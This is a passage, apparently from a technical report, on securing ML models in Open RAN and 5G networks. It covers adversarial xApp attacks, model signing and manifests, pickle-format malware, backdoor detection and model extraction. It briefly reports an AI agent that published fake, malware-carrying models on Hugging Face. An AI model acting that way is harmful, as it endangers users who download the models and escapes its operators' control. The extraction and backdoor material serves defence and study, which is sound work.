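Losada and colleagues cite an experiment in which one xApp attacked another through the near-real-time RIC. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran it on a laboratory 4G and 5G network that transmitted over the air, and reported it in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*. The target xApp classified interference so that the network could respond to it. One version used spectrograms, which are images of signal strength by frequency and time, and the other used ordinary performance measurements.

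The malicious xApp could alter both kinds of data in the RIC's database. It made small changes to the data, designed to mislead the classifier, without altering the classifier itself. Accuracy fell by up to 100 per cent for the version with spectrograms and by up to 96.3 per cent for the other. The network's performance also dropped significantly because it was responding to the wrong conditions.

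The team's defence was distillation, which trains one model on another's graded answers. A classifier gives each class *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities with

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 98 per cent at *T* = 1 but only 55 per cent at *T* = 20. The team trained a "teacher" at a high temperature and a "student" on the teacher's probabilities, then ran the student in the xApp. Learning from graded probabilities tends to make a model's answers change less abruptly when its input changes slightly. The student was up to 98.3 per cent accurate under attack and did better than adversarial training within the RIC's time limits.

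That figure applies only to the attacks the team tried. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already used stronger attacks to break distilled image classifiers every time. An attacker who expects distillation would presumably use similar attacks. A rule that stops other xApps from writing to the classifier's inputs would block this route, however clever the changes were.

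In the experiment with lookalike letters mentioned earlier, from *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, the malicious xApp also had write access to the shared data layer. The altered messages could crash conventional detectors, which could not process the unfamiliar characters, so an attacker could disable the detector before doing anything else. The proposed defence replaced the detector with a large language model, which kept running and checked each message in under 0.07 seconds, but its detection accuracy still needed work. A much simpler program that rejects unexpected characters would also prevent the crash.

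Both attacks required an xApp that could change another application's inputs, so write permissions are the first thing to fix. Hardened models add a second layer of defense against false data from a source that has write permission, such as a compromised base station.

### What the defences cost in delay and energy

A defence that runs before every decision can use up much of a near-real-time control loop. If the language model ran after Alimohammadi and colleagues' check for false reports, the two would take up to 120 milliseconds (70 + 50). That fits in a one-second loop but not in a 100-millisecond one. Distillation adds no time to each decision if the student is the same size as the model it replaces, because the extra work all happens during training.

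Encryption takes little time by comparison. Processors with built-in encryption instructions can encrypt more than a gigabyte a second, so a one-kilobyte report takes about a microsecond. Setting up a connection takes longer but happens rarely.

Few studies measure the energy that defences use. Losada and colleagues measured it for the partitioning method described earlier, using desktop computers and software that attributes power use to individual programs. They first tried different numbers of partitions with 20 per cent of the data poisoned, and chose 15 because more partitions lowered accuracy too far.

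Training with 500 partitions uses only about 200 watt-hours more, even though it produces more than thirty times as many models, probably because each model trains on a smaller share of the data. An operator that retrained monthly would use about 2.4 kWh more a year. If a sleeping cell saves 500 watts, one cell saves slightly more than that by sleeping for five hours. The loss of accuracy is therefore a much better reason than energy to avoid 500 partitions. The amounts would differ for a network model.

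Defences that run all day can use far more energy. A separate server for a competitor's xApps, or a graphics processor for a language model, would use about 2,600 kWh a year if it drew 300 watts. Hiding a model's timing and energy use also takes extra energy each time the model runs. Suppose a model takes between 4 and 10 milliseconds to answer, and 6 on average. To hide that variation, it would have to compute for 10 milliseconds on every input, which takes about two-thirds more energy. An operator should probably reserve this defence for models whose design is valuable enough to steal.

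### Does openness make models less safe?

The argument that Open RAN puts models at greater risk starts with its larger attack surface. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023) describes this as an inevitable result of the cloud-based, multi-vendor design, and the O-RAN Alliance's own threat model also says that the attack surface grows considerably. Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, warn that combining many vendors' products can leave a network more open to attacks and data breaches. For models, the most important new threat is another supplier's application running beside them with legitimate access, which doesn't happen when one company supplies a whole base station and all its software.

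Supporters of Open RAN answer that closed systems also have weaknesses, but outsiders can't see them. Traditional base stations use proprietary hardware, software and connections, which Kirana and colleagues say lock operators in to one vendor. If that vendor is slow to fix a flaw, the operator has to wait or replace the equipment at great expense. The Quad's *Open RAN Security Report*, written for the governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, covers both potential security advantages and challenges of Open RAN. In *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, Liang and Zhang (2026) credit the standard interfaces with greater flexibility and lower operating costs.

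Inspection helps detect tampering. The operator can collect a cell's load over O1 and compare it with the value in the near-real-time RIC's database. If the O1 value is 60 per cent and the database value is 6 per cent, something has gone wrong between the base station and the model. The comparison fails if the base station reports false values on both interfaces. With a closed product, the operator can compare the values only if the vendor gives access to both.

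However, open interfaces do not reveal a model's internals. The operator can see the inputs and outputs of vendor A's xApp, but the weights, hyperparameters and preprocessing code stay in a proprietary package. An inspector could miss a backdoor in that package just as easily as in a closed base station.

It is also harder to change the supplier of a model than of a radio unit. Suppose the operator removes vendor A's xApp after a breach. Vendor B can connect its own xApp to the same interfaces, but it may have to train a new model and repeat the hyperparameter search. This might take weeks if the operator kept the training measurements and its own test set, but if vendor A held them, the operator could be nearly as dependent on vendor A as before.

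Any operator that installs xApps from several suppliers takes on the risk that one xApp will harm another, but it gains from openness only if it has staff who compare the data, set narrow permissions and keep a replacement ready. A large operator may well end up safer than with a closed system, but a small one would probably do better with a few xApps from suppliers it knows well.

Open RAN specifications do not yet fully meet the principle of zero trust, which is that no program should be trusted merely because it is inside the network. According to O-RAN ALLIANCE, in March 2026 they reached "Initial", the second of four stages in the US government's zero trust model. The rating applies only to the specifications, and an operator's installed equipment may follow much older versions.

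## How can an operator tell that a model or its hyperparameters have been altered?

Access controls in the core and in Open RAN limit who can change a model, but they don't stop a disgruntled technician or someone using a stolen maintenance account. The operator therefore also needs a way to detect changes. For weights, this mostly means comparing digests. Hyperparameters are harder to check because they are stored in several places and people also change them for legitimate reasons.

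### Small settings with large effects

The isolation forest, a common type of anomaly detector, scores each session by how few random splits separate it from the rest and raises an alarm for the most unusual ones. In scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library, engineers can set the cut-off with a hyperparameter called contamination, the expected share of anomalies. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 per cent cuts the alarms on 10,000 sessions from about 100 to about 10. If there are 40 real attacks, all among the 100 most unusual sessions, the detector now misses at least 30 of them.

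The detector's decision trees stay the same, so a digest of the trees alone would still match. Operations staff may even welcome the drop in alerts.

An acceptance test can miss tampering that makes a model more accurate. For example, DP-SGD protects subscribers by adding noise during training, and the amount of noise is a hyperparameter. If an intruder lowers it, the next retraining will probably produce a model that scores higher on the test but leaks more about the people in its data. A learning rate set ten times too high is less worrying because it usually ruins the model, which then fails the test.

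Stealing hyperparameters mostly saves a rival time. If vendor A tried fifty combinations at three hours of training each, a rival with the best one needs three hours instead of 150. The rival also learns how much past data A found useful as input.

A thief doesn't always need the file. In *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, Wang and Gong (2018) calculated one kind of hyperparameter from a model's weights and training data. Many training programs minimise an error plus a penalty on large weights, L(*w*) + λR(*w*), where the hyperparameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the slope is zero:

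∇L(*w*) + λ∇R(*w*) = 0.

Someone who has the weights and the data, and knows the training method, can calculate every other term in this equation and solve for λ. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5, the error's slope there is −0.2, and the penalty is *w*², whose slope is 2*w* = 1. Then λ must be 0.2. The estimate is rougher for neural networks, whose training often stops short of the exact minimum, and the method doesn't reveal the learning rate. Even so, keeping the settings file secret achieves little if the weights and data are easy to copy.

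### Where the settings are kept

3GPP leaves the learning algorithm to vendors, so most hyperparameters have no standard location. The ones that matter to a running network are scattered.

| Setting | Where it usually sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, number of layers, hours of input | The vendor's training code or configuration, at the MTLF or in the SMO | The vendor's developers and maintenance staff |
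| Required performance, source of training data | The training request in 3GPP's management system | Any management client with write permission |
| Level at which analytics trigger a report | The subscription that a network function sends to the NWDAF | The subscribing function |
| An xApp's thresholds | A configuration file supplied with the xApp, or policies sent over A1 | SMO administrators, and rApps with permission to set policies |

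Reporting levels and xApp thresholds can change while the model is running, without any change to the model file. An operator should log the old value, the new value and the person or program responsible. It should also require a second person to approve any change that makes a detector raise fewer alerts.

### A manifest for the cell-load model

A manifest is a file that lists every part of a model with its digest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection, because separately signed files can drift out of step. For version 14 of the cell-load model, it might look like this:

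| Part | What the manifest records | What a check would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of the 8 MB file | A flipped sign, or a different model |
| Hyperparameters | Digest of the settings file | A shorter input window or a weaker penalty |
| Training and validation data | Digest of each dataset's list of daily files | Edited or missing reports |
| Test data | Digest and test score, which the operator adds | A score from an easier test |
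| Preprocessing code | Digest of the package | Loads scaled to 100 instead of 1 |
| Software | Library versions, compiler settings, random seed | A library with a known flaw |
| Operating rule | The 10 per cent threshold for cell sleep | A raised threshold that switches off busy cells |
| Identity | Model name, version 14, area, expiry date | An old model, or one for another region |

The whole manifest takes up a few kilobytes, so leaving parts out saves little space and creates a risk. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when publishers sign only some files, such as the weights, because an attacker can then edit the templates and configuration files around them. According to the paper, signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack.

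A digest of the settings file can reveal the settings, because anyone who can read the manifest can guess them and compare digests. Twenty plausible learning rates, 10 layer counts, 24 input lengths and 50 penalty strengths give 240,000 combinations, which a laptop can try in about a second. Adding a random 32-byte value to the file before computing the digest prevents this, as long as that value stays secret.

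CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. The vendor's training system could therefore sign version 14 as soon as training ends. The vendor would sign again at release, and the operator would sign after its own test. Compressing the model later to fit on a phone creates a new file, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each such transformation requires new digests and a new signature.

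### Checking before the model loads

With the manifest in place, the AnLF could load a model as follows:

1. It verifies the signatures and checks that each signer is on the operator's list for load models.
2. It checks the expiry date, and compares the version number with the lowest version the operator still accepts.
3. It decrypts the model and computes the digest of each file it will use.
4. It compares these digests, and the settings it is about to apply, with the manifest.
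5. If everything matches, it loads the model. Otherwise it keeps the previous version or falls back to fixed rules, and raises an alarm.

Computing a model's digest during the download adds little to delivery time. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that it added less than 0.1 per cent for models of 2 to 140 GB, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. For an 8 MB model, either method takes a small fraction of a second.

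When an operator checks a model file matters more than how fast the check runs. Kliukovkin's proposed design for KServe, an open-source platform for running models, checks the file only once, at startup. Another program in the same group of containers could alter the file afterwards, and if only the main program restarts, it reads the file again without a new check. An operator with small models can repeat the check at every load. File checks can't detect changes to weights already in memory, so operators need hardware protections for those.

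The operator can also pin a digest by writing the exact value it expects into its own configuration. This blocks every file that doesn't match, even one the vendor has signed, but someone must update the digest for each new version. It makes sense to use signatures to decide which models may enter testing, and then pin the digests of those that pass.

Checks made when a model is loaded do not catch someone who later changes a detector's threshold through the management system. To detect such a change, the operator can regularly compare the settings in use with the manifest and monitor the number of alarms. If 1 per cent of 10,000 daily sessions normally trigger an alarm, the daily count should average 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). A day with 10 alarms would be nine standard deviations below the average. A cautious intruder might lower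 the rate only to 0.9 per cent, giving about 90 alarms a day, which is within normal variation. Over 30 days, though, the total would be about 2,700 instead of 3,000, a difference much larger than the standard deviation of about 55. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, so small changes take longer to detect.

### Replacing keys and withdrawing models

Whoever steals a vendor's signing key can sign any model as the vendor. CoSAI says a leak of this kind let attackers sign malicious files in the SolarWinds incident, and describes short-lived signing certificates as the emerging standard. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains how Sigstore, an open-source signing system, uses such certificates. A developer proves their identity and signs with a temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. There is no long-lived key to steal,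 although a thief could still take over the developer's account. A telecom vendor may not want competitors to see when it releases models, so it would probably run a private log.

Vendors that keep long-lived signing keys should store them in dedicated hardware and replace them on a schedule. After each replacement, the operator needs to accept both the old and new keys for a while, or every model signed with the old key will immediately stop loading. During that overlap, the vendor uses the new key to re-sign the manifests still in use.

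If a thief copies the vendor's signing key on 1 March and the vendor finds out on 1 June, the operator must distrust everything signed with it in between. The thief can backdate the manifest, so the operator needs a log or timestamp from someone else to tell genuine February signatures from forged ones. If only one model is bad, revoking the key would also reject the good models signed with it. The operator instead needs a list of withdrawn versions, and short expiry dates for base stations that might miss an update to the list.

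An intruder without any key can still reinstall version 9, which has a known weakness. Its digests all match and its signature is genuine, but the version check in step 2 blocks it as long as the lowest accepted version is recorded somewhere the intruder can't edit.

Operators sometimes need to return to an earlier model, for example when version 14 performs badly during a festival. Lowering the accepted version would allow version 9 to be loaded again. It is safer to reissue the weights of version 13 as version 15, with a newly signed manifest. The operator should practise this before an outage makes it necessary.

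### Signing tools and bills of materials

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signed manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate file that holds the digest of each part of the model and one signature over the whole list. The standard works with any model format, so a telecom vendor could use it without opening up its proprietary files. It accepts a company's existing certificates as well as Sigstore. A vendor can sign or verify a model with a single command.

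Publishers have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked on signing with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

Checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin finds that enforcement is still manual when a model is downloaded for use. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one open-source project. The recurring patterns in how that code used the models included no check of a model's origin.

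An AI bill of materials adds licences, known limitations and the model's origins to the manifest. It builds on SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for listing software components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the original versions of both as too narrow for AI systems. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated these bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39 per cent named a dataset and 25 per cent gave any hyperparameters. Nearly all had a description, but just 0.22 per cent had one that was more than placeholder text.

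The generator could work only with what publishers had written down, and it may have missed some of that. An inventory made during training is more reliable. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that itself records the data, settings, software and results, then signs the record. Recording and signing took about 0.4 seconds, for training runs of 13 to 231 seconds. But engineers can run only workflows that the platform's owner has approved, and they can't add their own code. A vendor with proprietary methods would probably refuse to train there unless it ran the platform itself, in which case the operator would again have to trust the vendor.

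These figures all describe public models. No equivalent figures appear to exist for telecom vendors' models, so an operator has to ask each vendor.

### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but many contain executable instructions. Pickle, a format built into Python, stores an object as a short program that rebuilds it, and that program can call other functions on the computer. Opening a load-forecasting model saved this way could therefore also connect the computer to an intruder's server before the model makes any forecasts.

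Pickle is still popular. Monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to a count cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The safetensors format is safer because its files hold a simple header followed by the data, leaving no place for executable code. Hugging Face introduced it in 2022, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 6.6 per cent of models released with weights used it.

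Other formats have the same weakness. Keras, a machine-learning library, supports "Lambda" layers that can contain arbitrary code. For organisations that cannot stop using pickle, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes PickleBall, a loader that permits only approved instructions.

Counts of harmful files depend heavily on the method. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) examined 77,974 model files from repositories last updated in 2025 and flagged 23 as suspicious, or 0.03 per cent. *DITTO* (2026) looked at Hugging Face's own scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. The scanners had labelled 21 files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". The "caution" label, applied to about a third of the files, neither clears a file nor marks it as unsafe, so it gives little help to someone deciding whether to load one.

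A safe weight format does not protect the files beside the weights. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes one whose configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's code. If the user had allowed outside code, the attacker's code ran before the software read any weights. Another fake contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

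Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. In the main campaign, the attacker first hid a Windows program after the weights in the model file, and later edited the template that wraps each prompt so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program.

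A digest recorded at the first download would have exposed that later edit, but not the hidden program, which was already in the file. Checking the file's length can reveal this sort of addition. Two million weights of 4 bytes each take up exactly 8,000,000 bytes, plus a header of known size, so any extra bytes need an explanation.

A vendor that trains a small load model from scratch has little reason to download anything from Hugging Face. The danger is greater for larger models that read logs or signalling messages, because engineers often build them on a public model. Ericsson warns that adapting a pre-trained model without proper controls could bring persistent malware into the network. Operators could refuse pickle files and first open every outside model on a computer with no network connection.

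### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature lets an operator detect only changes made after signing, so it does not prove that the vendor trained the model honestly. A dishonest engineer at vendor A could plant a backdoor in version 14, and the vendor's system would sign it like any other version.

Recording the training data does not rule out tampering either. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass their platform's checks, and the signed record would then accurately describe the training of a bad model.

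### Searching for hidden triggers

Tests on held-back data rarely reveal a backdoor, even when nobody has tampered with the data. The December test set for the load model contains 2,976,000 reports (1,000 cells × 96 a day × 31 days). If the trigger is a pattern that occurs by chance once in ten million reports, the test set has only a 26 per cent chance of containing it. Even then, one forecast that is 50 points off changes the average error by less than 0.0001 points.

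Researchers have therefore built detectors that examine the model. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained many clean and backdoored models for the same task, put the same queries to all of them, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their answers. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 97 per cent. A hardened version scored around 90 per cent against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

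These scores are good, but an operator would still get many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look at the model, but not legal action against the vendor. The method also requires enough clean data to train the comparison models, and it was designed for classifiers, whereas a load model forecasts a number.

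Detection is harder still when the trigger resembles ordinary conditions, which is also where the input filter from Uddin and colleagues did worst.

No detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor using the mathematics of digital signatures. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only query the model can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the clean version. For certain training methods, they also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights. Simpler methods are enough to fool an ordinary acceptance test.

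### Rebuilding the model and comparing versions

A more direct check is to repeat the training from the records and compare the results. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) lists reproducible builds, benchmark datasets and training metadata among the ways to verify opaque models before an operator installs them.

Even simple steps are difficult to reproduce exactly. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs on smaller devices. They examined 198 of the most downloaded quantised models on Hugging Face, and none came with a full record of the software environment that produced it. They tried to recreate the files for four of these models from the published descriptions, and none of the main files matched. Once they had worked out two missing details,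 a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe, seven of eight files matched bit for bit. If a manifest recorded such details from the start, the operator would not have to work them out.

Without an exact match, the operator has to judge whether a difference is due to tampering. Liu and Tsai found that changes spread evenly over up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could go unnoticed among the normal differences between untampered builds. In the load model, that would be 4,000 weights. Their statistical test did not detect a small edit aimed at particular weights.

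Comparing behaviour is more practical for training, because training involves more randomness than rounding does. The operator could have someone train ten copies of the load model with different random seeds and note how far their forecasts differ in each cell. If honest copies stay within 2 points of one another and the delivered model is 40 points lower in 40 city-centre cells every evening, the random seed is not the cause. The operator has the data and the vendor has the code, and neither may want to share, so they may have to agree on an independent laboratory to train the copies. If the training data was poisoned, the copies will also agree with the poisoned model unless the laboratory leaves out the suspect sources.

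An easier check is to compare the model with an earlier version that the operator trusts. Before replacing version 13 with version 14, the operator can run both on the same month of inputs and ask the vendor to explain the cells where the outputs differ most. For the anomaly detector, the operator can replay 500 recorded attacks every night. If the detector normally catches 480 and one night catches 60, someone has probably changed its threshold, even if the settings file still shows the old value. The recordings need the same protection as test data, since an intruder who has them could make the detector respond to those 500 attacks and ignore others. Comparing versions may also miss a backdoor that was already in version 1, because every later version may produce the same outputs.

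## Can a model be stolen while it is in use?

Encryption and signatures protect a model's file, but an AnLF or xApp has to decrypt the model to run it and then has to share its outputs. A thief can read the decrypted weights from the memory of the machine that runs the model, or use the model's inputs and outputs to build a copy, which is called model extraction.

### Rebuilding a simple model from four answers

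Suppose a very simple load model uses three inputs: a cell's load now (*x*₁), its load an hour ago (*x*₂) and its load at the same time last week (*x*₃). The forecast is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*.

An attacker who can choose the inputs needs four queries.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | Answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | *b* = 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2.6 | *w*₁ = 2.6 − 2 = 0.6 |
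| (0, 1, 0) | 2.1 | *w*₂ = 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.25 | *w*₃ = 2.25 − 2 = 0.25 |

The attacker can now compute every forecast the model will make. Someone who can only observe the model's inputs and answers does almost as well, because four records give four equations with four unknowns, which have a single solution unless one record is redundant.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on commercial services. Copying a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries. The method also works for logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability *p*, because ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) recovers the sum. The researchers set up their own model on Amazon's service and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

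### Why deep networks take more work

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. While the sum is negative, an attacker can't learn anything about that neuron's weights from the network's answers. With three inputs, one layer of 20 ReLUs can divide the possible inputs into up to 1,351 regions, and the network follows a different linear formula in each. An attacker who wants the exact weights has to find the boundaries between these regions.

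Copying a model exactly takes many queries. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports an average of 54,100 for a perfect copy of a network with 20 hidden neurons. Networks with more hidden layers are harder to copy. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), earlier work had tested networks of up to 100,480 parameters with one hidden layer, but only up to 4,020 with two or three. The 2024 paper reports extracting a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, while the cell-load model has two million parameters. The exact methods also depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, whereas many models in use have 16-bit numbers, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026).

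Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack extra help, including access to the target's hidden values and parameters. On their largest network, the attack still recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered 51 to 57 neurons in that layer when the network used "leaky" ReLUs, which output a small negative number where ordinary ReLUs output zero. Leaky ReLUs were not always easier to recover in other networks and layers.

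Different weights can also produce identical answers. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving those coming out leaves the network's forecasts unchanged. Most thieves therefore settle for an approximation, training a substitute model on recorded inputs and answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual measures of success. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong. If an attack detector and its copy are each right on 90 of 100 sessions but make their mistakes on different ones, they agree on only 80.

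### Copies of two Open RAN models

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) copied an xApp that detects interference and an rApp that switches cells off to save power. In both cases the attacker was another application that sent no queries and could read the target's inputs and final decisions, but no probabilities.

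The xApp ran on a laboratory network that transmitted over the air. One version classified spectrograms, and 3,000 of them were enough to make a copy with 99.6 per cent fidelity. Another version used ordinary performance measurements, and 1,455 records were enough for 97.7 per cent fidelity. The testbed produced a record every half-second to a second, so an attacker could collect that many in 12 to 24 minutes.

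The rApp resembles the cell-load example. It reads how much of each cell's radio capacity is in use and decides which of two extra cells to switch on or off. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked it with 40 days of data from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes.

They tried several designs for the copy, then used each copy to prepare misleading inputs for the original. The table shows the results for the spectrogram xApp and the rApp at the strongest setting they tested.

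| Design of the copy | Fidelity to the xApp | xApp's accuracy under attack | Fidelity to the rApp | Attacks that changed the rApp's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 98.9% | 35.8% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 37.3% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 89.6% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 59.8% | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 68.5% |

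The MobileNet copy of the xApp did more damage than the ResNet copy, even though it agreed with the original far less often. An operator therefore can't assume that a rough copy is harmless.

The fidelity figures for the xApp are also less impressive than they look. The xApp has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and all the interference was of one type. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use models' explanations, warns that a copy can match the original on typical data and still differ on rare inputs. For example, a copy trained in quiet weeks may give wrong answers on New Year's Eve.

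An attacker gains little by extracting the load model. Anyone who can read the measurements can wait an hour and see the true load, which is a better training example than the model's forecast. Extraction makes more sense for an anomaly detector, because experts have to spend time working out the correct answers, or for an attacker who wants to know the original model's particular mistakes.

### Preparing misleading inputs offline

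An attacker who has a copy of a model can test as many attacks as they like on it without being detected. Finding a small input change that fools a model can take thousands of attempts, and each attempt on the live network could raise an alarm. The attacker can also compute the copy's gradient, which shows how the answer shifts when each input changes slightly, and use it to find the most effective change directly. Changes that fool the copy often fool the original too.

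Rehearsing on a copy also solves a timing problem. Gajjar and colleagues needed 1.4 seconds to compute a tailored change for one spectrogram with the MobileNet copy and 4 seconds with the DenseNet copy, but the near-real-time RIC's control loops last at most a second. At that speed, the DenseNet attack would have missed 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms. They therefore used the copy to compute one universal pattern in advance. Adding this pattern to an input takes practically no time, and it misleads the xApp on almost any input.

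With the pattern in place, the xApp failed to recognise interference, the network kept an unsuitable transmission setting, and error rates rose. In an emulator, the attack on the rApp switched off two of six extra cells at a busy time. Their users moved to a cell that was already serving others, and data rates dropped sharply. Distillation had worked well as a defence in the earlier experiment with a malicious xApp, but here it only forced the attacker to use slightly larger changes. Adversarial training lasted longer but also failed.

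The attacker still needs a way to alter the original model's inputs, such as write access to the RIC's database. That access also helps with copying the model. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) describes an xApp that writes false data and observes how a traffic-steering model reacts, which lets the attacker choose queries rather than only observe the model passively.

### Four defences and their weaknesses

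**Rate limits** cap how many answers each user gets. At 100 a day, the 54,100 queries needed for an exact copy of the small network would take almost a year and a half, and the vendor would probably have retrained the model by then. Approximate copies need fewer queries. Most of the 40 attack papers counted in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) used between 100 and 100,000. A management system that needs a forecast for each of 1,000 cells every 15 minutes gets 96,000 answers a day, so any limit high enough for the system to work would also let it copy the model. Query limits also have no effect on an application that reads other users' answers from a shared database.

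**Coarser answers** reveal less per query. If the linear model rounds its forecasts to whole percentages, the three unit inputs return 3, 2 and 2, which suggest weights of 1, 0 and 0. But if the attacker uses inputs of 100 instead, the answers are 62, 12 and 27, and the weights come out as 0.6, 0.1 and 0.25 again. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction took up to 100 times more queries when the model returned only the chosen class, without probabilities. For Gajjar and colleagues, who also saw only the chosen class, 3,000 examples were enough.

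Explaining a model's forecasts makes the model easier to steal. If the linear model returned its gradient with each forecast, a single answer would reveal all three weights, and the attacker could calculate the constant from them and the forecast. The O-RAN Alliance's mandatory headings for AI security include explainable models, so an operator should send detailed explanations only to the engineers who need them.

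**Query monitoring** looks for users whose inputs don't resemble normal traffic. It would easily catch the zero and unit inputs in the first table. It is much less likely to catch someone who sends realistic inputs or spreads them over several accounts, and it can't detect someone who only observes and sends no inputs. In a mobile network, logs of who reads a model's inputs and answers are probably more useful than logs of queries. They could show, for example, that an energy-saving xApp reads every decision of an interference detector, which should require a justification.

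**Watermarks** help a vendor recognise a model after it has been stolen. Before release, the vendor trains the model to give secret, arbitrary answers to a few unusual inputs. For example, a load that alternates between 13 and 87 per cent might always produce a forecast of 41.7. The vendor can later test a suspect model on these inputs. If there are 20 of them, and an unrelated model has an independent 5 per cent chance of coming close to each secret answer, its chance of matching all 20 is 0.05^20, which is practically zero.

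A watermark works best against someone who copied the model file. A thief who trained a substitute on ordinary traffic never saw the odd inputs that reveal the watermark, so the copy may lack it. Further training can also erase it from a stolen file. To check for the watermark, the vendor has to query the suspect model, which a rival is unlikely to allow. A watermark is also technically a backdoor, though a harmless one, so a vendor that doesn't tell the operator about it may have to explain it when a backdoor detector finds it.

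### Reading the weights from the machine

A running model's weights sit in memory, usually unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a service copies them into a graphics processor's memory at startup and leaves them there, making them an unusually stable target. The paper considers three attackers: other software on the same infrastructure, a malicious graphics processor connected to the same system, and a person with physical access.

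An attacker can also try to infer the weights from how much power a chip draws. This works well on encryption keys, but Qaiss and colleagues found it much harder on models. In their simulation, where the attacker measured the leaked signal perfectly, recovering the key of a common cipher took fewer than ten measurements. A usable copy of an eight-layer network took 5,000, and 200,000 were not enough for a network with 21 layers. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

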